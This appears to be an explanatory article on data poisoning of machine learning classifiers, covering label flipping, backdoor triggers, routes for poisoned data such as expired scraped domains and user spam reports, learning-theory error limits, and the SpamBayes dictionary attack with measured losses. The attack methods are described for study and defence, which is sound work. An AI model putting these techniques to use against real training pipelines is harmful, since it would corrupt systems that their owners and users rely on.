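# Data poisoning with mislabelled training data and its effect on model accuracy

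## What data poisoning is and how a poisoned training set is built

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data, the examples from which the system learns. The attacker slips in false or misleading examples, which cause the trained model to make mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. The simplest method is to give examples the wrong labels. If an attacker labels dogs as parrots in a set of animal photographs, a model trained on that set misjudges ordinary photographs more often. Poisoning happens before a model goes into use, whereas in evasion someone disguises an input to fool a finished model without changing the model.

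The idea of data poisoning comes from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Most later work concerns image classifiers, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers.

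### Classifiers, labels and loss

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or an email, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Its training data consist of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, the name of the class to which x supposedly belongs. For each input, the classifier returns a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

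Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its average loss on the training examples. The loss is a penalty for each prediction, commonly cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the data. Suppose a model that chooses between "dog" and "parrot" gives a photograph of a dog a 99% probability of being a dog. If the label is "dog", the loss is about 0.01. If someone has changed the label to "parrot", the loss for the same prediction is about 4.6, more than 450 times as large. The training procedure has only the labels to indicate the right answer, so it reduces the loss by shifting the model towards the false one.

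In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe this procedure, usually called empirical risk minimisation, and point out that it assumes the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same distribution. When that holds, a low average loss in training is a fair guide to few errors afterwards. An attacker who controls some of the training examples breaks the assumption. Researchers therefore measure the damage on test examples that the attacker has not touched. The share of these that the model classifies correctly is called its clean test accuracy, or utility.

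### From a benign set to a poisoned one

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2022), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, describe the construction in three steps. The attacker first creates a malicious dataset, D_m, for instance by assigning a set of samples to the wrong classes. The attacker then inserts it into the benign training set D, which gives the poisoned set

D_p = D_m || D,

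where the two bars mean that one set follows the other in a single collection. Finally the victim trains on D_p in the usual way. The training program is the same as before, and so is the model's design. Salem and colleagues give the purpose as damage to the model's accuracy; their own invention, model hijacking, uses the same access to the data but has to leave accuracy intact.

Notation varies between papers, but *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) both use D_p for the malicious examples alone.

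Joining the sets has a simple effect on the quantity that training minimises. Let D hold n examples and D_m hold m, and write L(D) for the average loss on a set. Then

L(D_p) = (1 − r) · L(D) + r · L(D_m), with r = m / (n + m).

The poisoning rate, r, is the share of the whole poisoned set that is malicious, and it is also the exact weight that the attacker's examples carry in the average. An attacker can gain influence by adding examples, which raises r, or by keeping r fixed and choosing examples whose loss changes steeply as the model's parameters change, so that each one has more effect on the result. Random mislabelling relies on the number of examples, while optimised poison, which the attacker computes against a particular kind of learner, relies on which examples are chosen.

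### Counting the poison

Papers report the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of either the whole training set or the benign examples alone. If an attacker adds 10,000 examples to a benign set of 50,000, the first measure gives 17% and the second gives 20%. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add εn points to n clean ones, as do Lu and colleagues, so their percentages refer to the benign set. Poisoned examples equal to a fraction ε of the benign set make up ε / (1 + ε) of the whole. The difference hardly matters at 3%, which becomes 2.9%, but it does at 30%, which becomes 23%.

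Everything so far describes insertion, which keeps all the benign examples. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of examples already in the set, so each false example replaces a correct one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained on 8,000 images at a time from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from Fashion-MNIST, its counterpart with pictures of clothing. For a 20% attack, they picked 1,600 images at random and gave each a random wrong label, which left 6,400 correct examples. If they had inserted 1,600 mislabelled images instead, all 8,000 correct ones would have remained and the poisoning rate would have been about 17%. They would have needed to insert 2,000 to reach 20%.

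At equal poisoning rates, the ratio of false to correct examples is therefore the same, one to four in this case, and flipping does extra harm only by destroying correct data, which should matter most when data are scarce. The two attacks differ more in what the attacker must be able to do. Insertion requires only a way to contribute data. Systems constantly take in new product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, as Steinhardt and colleagues observe, whereas altering existing records requires breaking into the system first. Lu and colleagues also consider insertion the more realistic assumption. An attacker who helps label the data can flip labels without breaking in, but cannot choose which images or texts are in the set.

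The term "label flipping" is used loosely. The glossary of the NIST taxonomy reserves it for an adversary who can change only the training labels, while the main text also applies it to newly generated examples with incorrect labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) more clearly separates attacks that alter only labels, attacks that alter only content, and attacks that replace whole training points with arbitrary ones. An attack that alters only the content and keeps the original label is a clean-label attack. It suits situations in which someone else labels the data and would correct an obvious mistake.

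### What the attacker wants

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise a model's overall error rate. NIST calls it availability poisoning, and its current definition, in the March 2025 edition, describes "indiscriminate degradation of the ML model on all samples", severe enough to effectively prevent the model's use. "Availability" has a narrower sense in older work. Barreno and colleagues, writing about security filters in 2010, described availability attacks as usually working through false positives, which are harmless items that the filter blocks. If the filter let hostile items through, they called it an integrity attack, however many items got past. Under their definitions, poisoning that makes a virus detector miss half of all viruses is an integrity attack, while a reader of the NIST text might well classify it as an availability attack.

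In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify chosen inputs or one chosen class, and is content for it to work correctly on everything else. For example, the attacker may want the model to classify one photograph of a dog as a parrot but still recognise other dogs. A backdoor is a planted response to a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. The attacker adds the mark to some training images, labels them all with one class, and later adds it to any input they want the model to assign to that class. Of these attacks, only the backdoor requires the attacker to alter inputs both before and after training.

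These goals affect clean accuracy very differently. Khan and Abusaqer also tried a backdoor, a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of the image. When they poisoned between 5% and 20% of the digit training images, accuracy on clean test images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in each of their three types of classifier. Yet the classifiers assigned at least 98.5% of the test images with the square to the attacker's class. This percentage, called the attack success rate, is the measure that matters for targeted and backdoor attacks, which are designed to keep clean accuracy steady. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives this steady accuracy as the reason targeted attacks are harder to detect than indiscriminate ones.

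Indiscriminate poisoning can be hard to find in the training data even when the finished model performs noticeably badly. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls such attacks often difficult to detect because the malicious examples can resemble clean data statistically. In their NIST work, Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance metrics usually reveal these attacks, but they are concerned with noticing the model's poor performance rather than finding the bad examples.

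### What the attacker knows

Attackers may know the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, or only some of these. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge for indiscriminate attacks. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all of this and the test data. A "training-only" attacker lacks the test data, and a "training-data-only" attacker has only the training examples. The NIST taxonomy uses broader security terms. White-box means full knowledge of the system, black-box means little or none, and gray-box covers cases in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters.

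An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target model or its training data can often still poison it. Cinà and colleagues describe the usual workaround, in which the attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it and computes malicious examples against the surrogate. These examples frequently work on the real target too. Random mislabelling requires even less knowledge, since the attacker only needs to know which labels exist.

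Many studies assume the attacker has full knowledge. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this choice with an old rule of cryptography, that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy, and add that determined attackers can often work out the details. Barreno and colleagues also prefer to overestimate the attacker. This is sensible for testing a defence, but it means that an accuracy loss from a white-box experiment is close to a worst case, and a poor estimate of what an outsider with a few hundred fake accounts would achieve. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that attacks based on the training data alone are weak and often fail against deep neural networks.

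### How the poison gets in

Some systems learn from their users' reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of defending Google's services, Bursztein (2018) writes that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead the Gmail filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers controlled both parts of each training example because they wrote the messages and supplied the labels. Bursztein advises preventing any small group of users or addresses from accounting for a large fraction of the training data, which in effect caps the poisoning rate.

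An attacker who poisons data through crowd labelling controls only the labels. Companies pay anonymous workers small fees to label images, and even honest workers make mistakes. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) argues that a group of colluding workers could hide their deliberate mislabelling among these mistakes. In malware detection, by contrast, attackers can submit any file they like to a shared threat database, as the NIST taxonomy notes, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label. The attackers therefore can't mislabel the files and are limited to clean-label attacks.

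An attacker can place material on a web page and wait for developers to scrape it, which Lu and colleagues call passive manipulation. The large image collections LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier research which found that someone who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of this kind, or about 40,000 images in a set of 400 million.

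The remaining route for poisoned data is shared training. In federated learning, many participants each train on their own data and send only their model updates to a central server, which combines them. Each participant's examples stay private, so nobody else can check the labels.

### When a drop in accuracy gives the attack away

An attacker may also be the party that trains the model, rather than someone who supplies data. Suppose a company lacks the computers to train a large model and hires another firm to do it. The company hands over its data and a description of the model it wants, but keeps back a test set that the firm never sees. The firm runs the whole training procedure, and the company cannot tell what data it really used. However, the company can measure the finished model's accuracy on the withheld test set and reject the model if it gets too many examples wrong. The survey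 by Cinà and colleagues concludes that poisoning meant to raise the error rate is not feasible in this setting. The attacks it records there are backdoors, which pass the test because the test images don't contain the trigger. The survey also mentions "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower but can leave its predictions correct.

The check is less effective for victims who collect data from outside and train the model themselves. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe the usual practice, in which the user collects a dataset and splits it into a training part and a test part. Malicious examples can then end up in both parts, so the accuracy that the user measures is no longer clean accuracy. The user may also have no unpoisoned model for comparison, and may accept 81% accuracy without knowing that 84% was possible. Even a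 victim who notices the poisoning must find the bad examples or collect new data. Steinhardt and colleagues compare indiscriminate poisoning to a denial-of-service attack, and by that comparison detection is only a partial defence, because the victim still has no usable model.

### A worked example

A very simple classifier shows how much the choice of malicious examples matters. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with unit variance, whose mean is −1 for the first class and +1 for the second. The training set holds 100 examples of each class. The learner computes the average of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearer, so the boundary lies halfway between the two averages.

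For simplicity, this example assumes that the sample averages are exactly −1 and +1, which puts the boundary at 0. An input of either class falls on the correct side unless it is more than one standard deviation from its class average towards the other class, so 84.1% of inputs are classified correctly.

Now the attacker inserts ten examples at position x, all labelled as the first class. The poisoning rate is 10 in 210, or 4.8% (the ten examples equal 5% of the benign set). The average of the first class becomes (−100 + 10x) / 110, and the average of the second class stays at +1.

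| Position of the ten examples | Average of first class | Boundary | Accuracy on first class | Accuracy on second class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | −1.00 | 0.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| +1 | −0.82 | 0.09 | 86.2% | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| +10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% |
| +30 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 0.8% | 65.9% | 33.3% |

Examples at +1 are typical members of the second class labelled as the first, which is what simple mislabelling produces. They lower accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, because the boundary hardly moves and the errors this adds in one class nearly cancel those it removes in the other. Flipping the labels of ten typical second-class examples would have the same effect here, since this learner uses only the class averages and the remaining 90 would still average +1.

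At +10, accuracy falls by about three points, all of it on the second class. At +30, the average of the first class has moved past that of the second, which reverses the classifier. It assigns everything above 1.41 to the first class and everything below to the second, and does worse than chance. This reversal happens once x exceeds 21. Accuracy drops from about 74% just before that point to about 26% just after it, then climbs slowly towards 50% as the ten examples move further out, because the classifier ends up putting nearly every input in the second class. The attacker therefore does the most damage by placing the examples just beyond 21 rather than at the most extreme values available.

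One example would be enough if the attacker could place it anywhere. A single point beyond +201 with the first label also reverses the classes, at a poisoning rate of half a percent. Steinhardt and colleagues note more generally that one malicious example can sometimes change a model arbitrarily if the victim trains on all the data without checking it. But a value of 201, or even 30, is obvious among data that mostly lie between −4 and +4, and the crudest sanitization, which removes suspect examples before training, would catch it.

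The effect of poisoning depends as much on the learning algorithm as on where the poisoned examples are placed. This classifier uses the average of each class, and a single extreme value can shift an average by any amount. If it had used the median instead, ten examples at +30 would have moved the boundary by less than a tenth of a unit, and accuracy would have stayed at about 84.1%.

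## The error that no learner can avoid on maliciously corrupted data

Ten bad examples in 210 can ruin a classifier built on averages but barely affect one built on medians. According to learning theory, even the best possible learner can lose an amount of accuracy close to the poisoning rate. If an attacker controls 10% of the training set, then in the worst case no learner that gives fixed answers can guarantee an error rate below 11.1%.

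### The malicious error model

The result belongs to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In its two-class form, an unknown target rule gives every input its correct label, and the learner knows only that this rule belongs to a given class. The learner must use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule whose error rate on new inputs is at most ε. It must succeed for any distribution of inputs.

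In 1985 Valiant introduced an adversary who, with probability η independently for each training example, chooses both the input and the label. Otherwise the learner receives a correctly labelled example. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li worked out how much of this corruption any learner can tolerate. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm. They justify these pessimistic assumptions by noting that real errors, such as hardware faults, may be rare but can corrupt data unpredictably.

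η is the poisoning rate, apart from chance variation. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the malicious adversary as roughly one that receives (1 − η)n clean examples and adds ηn of its own, but cannot remove any. This is the insertion attack D_p = D_m || D. The ratio η/(1 − η), which recurs below, is therefore the number of malicious examples divided by the number of benign ones.

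### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,000 messages, 100 of them from an attacker. One newsletter makes up a ninth of all genuine mail, so about 100 of the 900 genuine messages are copies of it. Rule A classifies the newsletter as spam and rule B classifies it as legitimate, but the two rules agree on every other message.

If rule A is correct, the 100 benign copies of the newsletter are labelled "spam", and the attacker submits 100 more labelled "legitimate". If rule B is correct, the attacker does the reverse. Either way, the filter receives 200 copies, half with each label, and the same 800 other messages, so it cannot tell from the data which rule is correct. A filter that always blocks the newsletter makes no errors if rule A is correct but misjudges a ninth of all mail if rule B is. For a filter that always accepts it, these error rates are swapped.

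In general, let the disputed input have probability ε. Its correctly labelled copies make up (1 − η)ε of the training set, and the adversary spends its entire share, η, on copies with the opposite label. The labels balance when

η = (1 − η)ε, which gives ε = η / (1 − η).

For η = 10% this is 11.1%. Neither a larger sample nor more computing power helps, because both situations produce the same distribution of examples. Kearns and Li state the result as a limit on the malicious rate, which must be less than ε/(1 + ε) to guarantee an error below ε. For an accuracy of 90%, the limit is 9.1%. Their proof uses four inputs and separate streams of positive and negative examples, but it also relies on the learner being unable to tell two rules apart. An adversary that controls a larger share of the examples than it needs can submit some honest ones, so a higher malicious rate never helps the learner.

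Mahloujifar and Diochnos (2018) point out that Kearns and Li's proof depends on wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution. The newsletter attack also uses only ordinary inputs with false labels. An outlier filter could catch the extreme values that wrecked the averaging classifier, but it would not flag any single newsletter message. It might detect that the newsletter had become unusually common, but that would not identify the mislabelled copies.

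A learner can also match the limit by choosing the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The target rule disagrees only with malicious examples, of which there are at most ηn, so the chosen rule also disagrees with at most ηn examples. Even if all of those are benign, the chosen rule's error rate on the (1 − η)n benign examples is at most η/(1 − η). With enough examples, its error rate on new inputs will be close to its error rate on the benign set. The number needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

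Finding that rule may take impractically long. Kearns and Li studied conjunctions, which are rules such as "contains a link and does not come from a known sender". They showed that an efficient algorithm that outputs a conjunction and comes close to the limit would also improve on the best known approximation for set cover, a standard hard problem in optimisation.

### Halving the limit with randomised predictions

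A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter misclassifies half of them, or 5.6% of all mail, whether rule A or rule B is correct. No filter can guarantee a lower error rate, because its probability of misclassifying a copy if rule A is correct and its probability of misclassifying it if rule B is correct add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more. A filter that always gave the newsletter the same label would make no errors under one of the two rules, whereas the coin toss makes errors under both.

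A learner can easily toss a coin on disputed inputs if it knows which ones they are, but it usually does not. In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved that randomised predictions cannot reduce the error below half of η/(1 − η). They could approach that error only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, which lets the learner memorise labels. With a sample of practical size, they reached an error of six sevenths of η/(1 − η), or 9.5% for η = 10%, but had no efficient way to run the procedure.

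*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closed the gap with an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the 5.6%, using a number of examples proportional to d/ε², where d is the VC dimension. The algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of candidate rules and looks for predictions that would do well whichever candidate is the target. In each round, it finds the candidate for which its current predictions would do worst and shifts the mixture towards that rule. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

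The finished model classifies an input by drawing seven rules from the mixture and taking a majority vote, except that with probability 3/19 it uses a single rule. Voting makes predictions more certain where most rules agree and leaves them close to 50/50 where the rules are split about evenly. Blanc also proved that picking one rule at random from a mixture, without voting, cannot reach the limit. The algorithm is efficient only if the learner already has a fast way to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, so the computational difficulty remains.

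The 11.1% limit for fixed answers depends on a single "heavy" input, one so common that it accounts for a ninth of the distribution. Blanc shows that without heavy inputs, a learner can convert randomised predictions into fixed ones with almost the same error. Suppose each input is a number, and two candidate thresholds have 11.1% of the inputs between them, none of which recurs often. The adversary fills the gap with examples that carry the opposite label. A learner that puts its boundary in the middle of the gap errs on 5.6% of inputs whichever threshold is correct, without randomising. Exact copies are common in email but rare among photographs. Where a heavy input exists, Blanc sees little reason not to memorise its label, and someone could check the newsletter's label by looking at it.

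### Attackers who can remove or relabel examples

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, gave the adversary more power. Their "nasty" adversary sees the whole clean training set, then replaces any examples it chooses with anything it likes. The number it may replace is random and averages a fraction η of the set. They proved that no algorithm can get its error below 2η for any non-trivial class of rules. Later authors have narrowed this result to algorithms with fixed answers.

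An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than one who inserts messages, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one. Suppose the newsletter makes up 200 of 1,000 clean messages. If the attacker relabels 100 of the copies, 100 copies have each label, and a fixed answer risks an error on 20% of all mail. An attacker who inserted 100 messages instead could only balance the labels of a newsletter that made up a ninth of the mail, so flipping chosen labels has almost twice the effect on the worst-case error.

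This attack changes only labels, so the 2η limit also holds for an adversary that can't alter anything else. Blanc shows that randomised predictions lower the limit for label-only attacks to η, using a different algorithm from the one for malicious noise. No single algorithm can reach the optimum for both label-only attacks and malicious noise.

Against the full nasty adversary, the lowest error that randomised predictions can guarantee is 1.5η, because deleting examples allows a second kind of attack. Suppose a newsletter and a standard invoice each make up 10% of the mail, and every other message is rare. The attacker removes all but one of the invoices, mislabels the one that remains, and replaces the rest with copies of the newsletter that carry the wrong label. Guessing the newsletter's label at random adds 5% to the filter's error. The remaining invoice looks like any other rare message,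 and nearly all of those are labelled correctly, so the filter accepts its label and misclassifies the 10% of future mail that consists of invoices.

A filter that knew the usual make-up of its mail could detect that invoices were missing and guess at random on them too, which would lower the total error from 15% to 10%. Blanc proves that, in general, a learner that knows the distribution of inputs can achieve an error of η. A trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs is enough, though it has to be somewhat larger than the labelled training set. Finding an efficient algorithm for this case is still an open problem.

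| What the attacker can do | Limit for fixed answers | Limit for randomised predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η); 11.1% at η = 10% | half of η/(1 − η); 5.6% |
| Replace chosen examples, input distribution unknown to the learner (nasty noise) | 2η; 20% | 1.5η; 15% |
| Replace chosen examples, input distribution known | 2η; 20% | η; 10% |
| Change chosen labels only | 2η; 20% | η; 10% |

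The table does not account for computing time. Blanc and colleagues found in 2025 that an efficient algorithm that withstands malicious noise can be adapted to nasty noise if it works for every distribution of inputs, because removing examples amounts to changing the distribution. The conversion turns an error of τ into about τ(1 − η) + η, so 5.6% becomes 15%. Blanc's 2026 results show that this overhead is the smallest possible.

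The gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large for algorithms that work only on one known distribution. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Blanc and colleagues constructed artificial problems in which part of the training data encodes a secret key. A malicious attacker can only add examples that contradict parts of the key, so the learner can tell from the conflicting labels which parts are unreliable, whereas a nasty attacker can overwrite those parts without leaving a trace.

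The gap shrinks to about a factor of two in the noise rate for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs (two copies of an input with opposite labels). Against such an algorithm, an attacker who can only insert examples needs two false copies to match one replacement, one to cancel the correct example and one to take its place.

### Random label noise

Labelling mistakes are far less harmful when no adversary chooses them. In random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird formalised in 1988, each label in a two-class problem flips with the same probability η, independently of the input. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a chapter of Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, shows that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to tolerate any noise rate below one half and still reach any accuracy the user asks for. At a noise rate of 10%, about 90 of 100 copies of the newsletter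 keep the correct label, so the majority label is correct.

The same holds for whole rules. A rule whose true error rate is e disagrees with a share

η + (1 − 2η)e

of the noisy examples. As long as η is below one half, this share is smallest for the target rule, where e = 0. But the differences shrink as the noise grows. At η = 40%, the target disagrees with 40% of the examples and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs disagrees with 42%, so the learner needs a large sample to tell them apart. At one half, every label is a coin toss and learning is impossible.

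Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), identified a broad family of algorithms that can tolerate this noise. They use only estimates of probabilities over the whole distribution, never individual examples, and a learner can correct those estimates for the flipped labels. The random wrong labels that Khan and Abusaqer gave to images of digits resemble this noise more than malicious noise, though with ten classes instead of two.

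### How ordinary training compares with the limits

Valiant suspected that under malicious errors "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li saw their limit as partial confirmation. For small amounts of poison, however, the limit is fairly reassuring. Someone who bought expired domains and controlled 0.01% of a large image collection could force an ideal learner to accept only about 0.01% more errors overall. But all of those errors could fall on the same kind of input, as they do with the newsletter, so the limit offers little protection against targeted poisoning.

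The limits are also worst cases, meaning that there is some distribution and some pair of rules for which no learner can do better. A good learner loses less accuracy on a dataset where no two plausible rules differ on so large a share of inputs, or where the attacker does not know which inputs to target. Certified training, by contrast, calculates a bound for the given dataset.

Ordinary learning procedures can do much worse than the optimum, as the averaging classifier did. The counting argument also applies to tasks like that one, where even the best rule makes some errors. It shows that the poison can add at most m/n, here five percentage points, to the benign-set error of the rule with the fewest disagreements. Ignoring sampling error, a learner that chose its boundary this way would have kept an accuracy of at least 79% wherever the attacker put the ten examples, compared with 33% for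 the averaging classifier.

A single false label can ruin some algorithms. The textbook chapter describes a standard method for learning conjunctions, which starts with every possible condition and deletes any that fails in a positive example. If the target is "contains a link and contains the word *prize*", one blank message mislabelled as spam makes the algorithm permanently delete both conditions, along with every other "contains" condition.

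Learning from one class alone is also vulnerable to corrupted data. Kearns and Li proved that an algorithm learning a conjunction over n yes-or-no features from only positive examples can tolerate only a malicious error rate below ε/(n − 1). With 100 features and a target error ε of 10%, that limit is about one bad example in a thousand.

Even random label noise limits boosting, a widely used method that combines many weak rules, each slightly better than chance, into an accurate classifier. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient boosting algorithm that treats its source of weak rules as a black box can guarantee an error below the noise rate. With 10% of labels flipped at random, such an algorithm cannot guarantee less than 10% error, although other methods can in principle bring the error as close to zero as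 the user likes.

Most modern classifiers minimise cross-entropy rather than the number of disagreements. A malicious example adds at most one to the number of disagreements, but its cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the counting argument gives no guarantee for these classifiers either.

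## Poisoned spam filters

If an attacker supplies 1% of the training data, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy. SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, lost far more. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made it misclassify 36% of legitimate email by supplying 1% of its training messages, all of which were spam and labelled "spam".

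SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. It sorts mail into "spam", "ham" (legitimate mail) and "unsure". BogoFilter and part of SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm, but SpamAssassin also relies on hand-written rules that this kind of attack does not affect.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

The filter splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. Let s(w) be the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word w, and h(w) the share of the ham messages that do. The raw score of the word is

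P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)).

A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to ham. A word that has appeared in only one or two messages gives weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a neutral 0.5. With the default settings, the adjusted score is

f(w) = (0.5 + N(w) · P(w)) / (1 + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training messages of either kind that contain the word. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, points out that this adjustment also prevents a simple attack. Without it, a word found only in ham would score exactly zero, and since the filter in effect multiplies the scores together, a spammer could get any message through by including one such word.

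To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. For n tokens, it calculates

A = Pr(X > −2 Σ ln f(w)) and B = Pr(X > −2 Σ ln(1 − f(w))),

where X follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and B is close to 1 when they look like ham. The message score is (1 + A − B) / 2. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less is ham, one that scores above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is unsure.

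### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The recipient or the filter itself marks them as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam score of nearly every word in them. Legitimate mail uses the same words, so the filter becomes more likely to classify it as spam.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "meeting" occurs in 50 of the spam messages and 500 of the ham. These are 1% of the spam and 10% of the ham, so its raw score is 1/11, or 0.091, and its adjusted score is 0.092. The attacker now adds 101 dictionary emails, which make up 1% of the poisoned set. "Meeting" then occurs in 151 of 5,101 spam messages, and its adjusted score rises to 0.229. The effect on rarer words is much larger:

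| Word | Ham messages containing it | Spam messages containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 50 | 0.092 | 0.229 |
| "turbine" | 10 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.905 |
| A word new to the filter | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.995 |

An attacker needs only 101 dictionary emails to turn "turbine" from strong evidence of ham into strong evidence of spam. "Meeting" still counts as evidence of ham at that point, and making it neutral would take 500 emails, or 4.8% of the poisoned set. After the 101 emails, the score of a legitimate message containing five words like "meeting" and five like "turbine" rises from almost 0 to 0.78, which is classed as unsure. With three words like "meeting" and seven like "turbine", the score rises to 0.97 and the message goes to the spam folder. Nelson notes that the attacker faces a trade-off, because the words that are easiest to shift are also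 the least likely to appear in future mail.

A dictionary email is unsolicited junk, so "spam" is the correct label for the whole message, and a check of every label in the training set would find no errors. The harmful association comes entirely from the email's content, because the filter applies the label to each word separately. For a learner that ignores word order and meaning, a dictionary email marked as spam has much the same effect as a very long legitimate email mislabelled as spam.

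Unlike an attacker who uses optimised poison, this attacker doesn't have to compute anything. Adding one word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and a higher word score hardly ever lowers the score of a message. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the best attack email would contain every possible token, including names, slang and misspellings. No real email could contain them all, but they simulated this "optimal" attack as an upper limit and treated dictionaries as approximations to it.

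### How much legitimate mail the filter lost

The researchers drew their emails from a collection of 92,189 messages, 52,790 of them spam, which the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) released in 2005. The legitimate messages came from Enron, an energy company whose email became public after its collapse. In the main experiment, they trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They added attack emails at six poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and tested the filter on held-out messages.

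They compared the optimal attack with two real word lists. Aspell, a spelling checker, supplied an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other list contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list was shorter but did more damage, because people write emails with slang and spelling mistakes that a dictionary leaves out. By Nelson's count, about 26,600 of the Usenet words appeared in the TREC mail, compared with 16,100 of Aspell's.

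The 36% loss comes from the Usenet list at a rate of 1%. The Aspell attack did less harm at that rate, but the researchers thought it still did enough that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. As the rate increased, the optimal attack quickly made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) reports that the results hardly changed with 2,000 training messages instead of 10,000, or when spam made up 75% or 90% of the training mail.

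In their 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues gave a fuller breakdown for smaller mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, again at a poisoning rate of 1%. The last column below averages the shares of ham and spam that the filter classified correctly. This average equals the filter's accuracy on a mailbox that is half spam, counting "unsure" as an error.

| Attack | Ham classified as ham | Ham classified as unsure | Ham classified as spam | Spam classified as spam | Overall accuracy |
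|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% | 82% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% | 73% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% | 52% |

The attacks made the filter better at catching spam, so overall accuracy understates the damage. The Aspell attack lowered overall accuracy by only about six points, but a third of legitimate messages were no longer classified as ham. Under the Usenet attack, the filter failed to recognise 53% of legitimate mail, compared with 36% in the earlier paper. The earlier paper does not split its 36% into spam and unsure, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

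A poisoning rate of 1% also understates how much text the attacker supplied. At 2%, or 204 messages, the Usenet emails held 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell emails held 7 times as many, so more than 85% of the training tokens came from the attacker. SpamBayes gives a message the same weight for each word however many words it contains, so one email of 90,000 words changes 90,000 scores.

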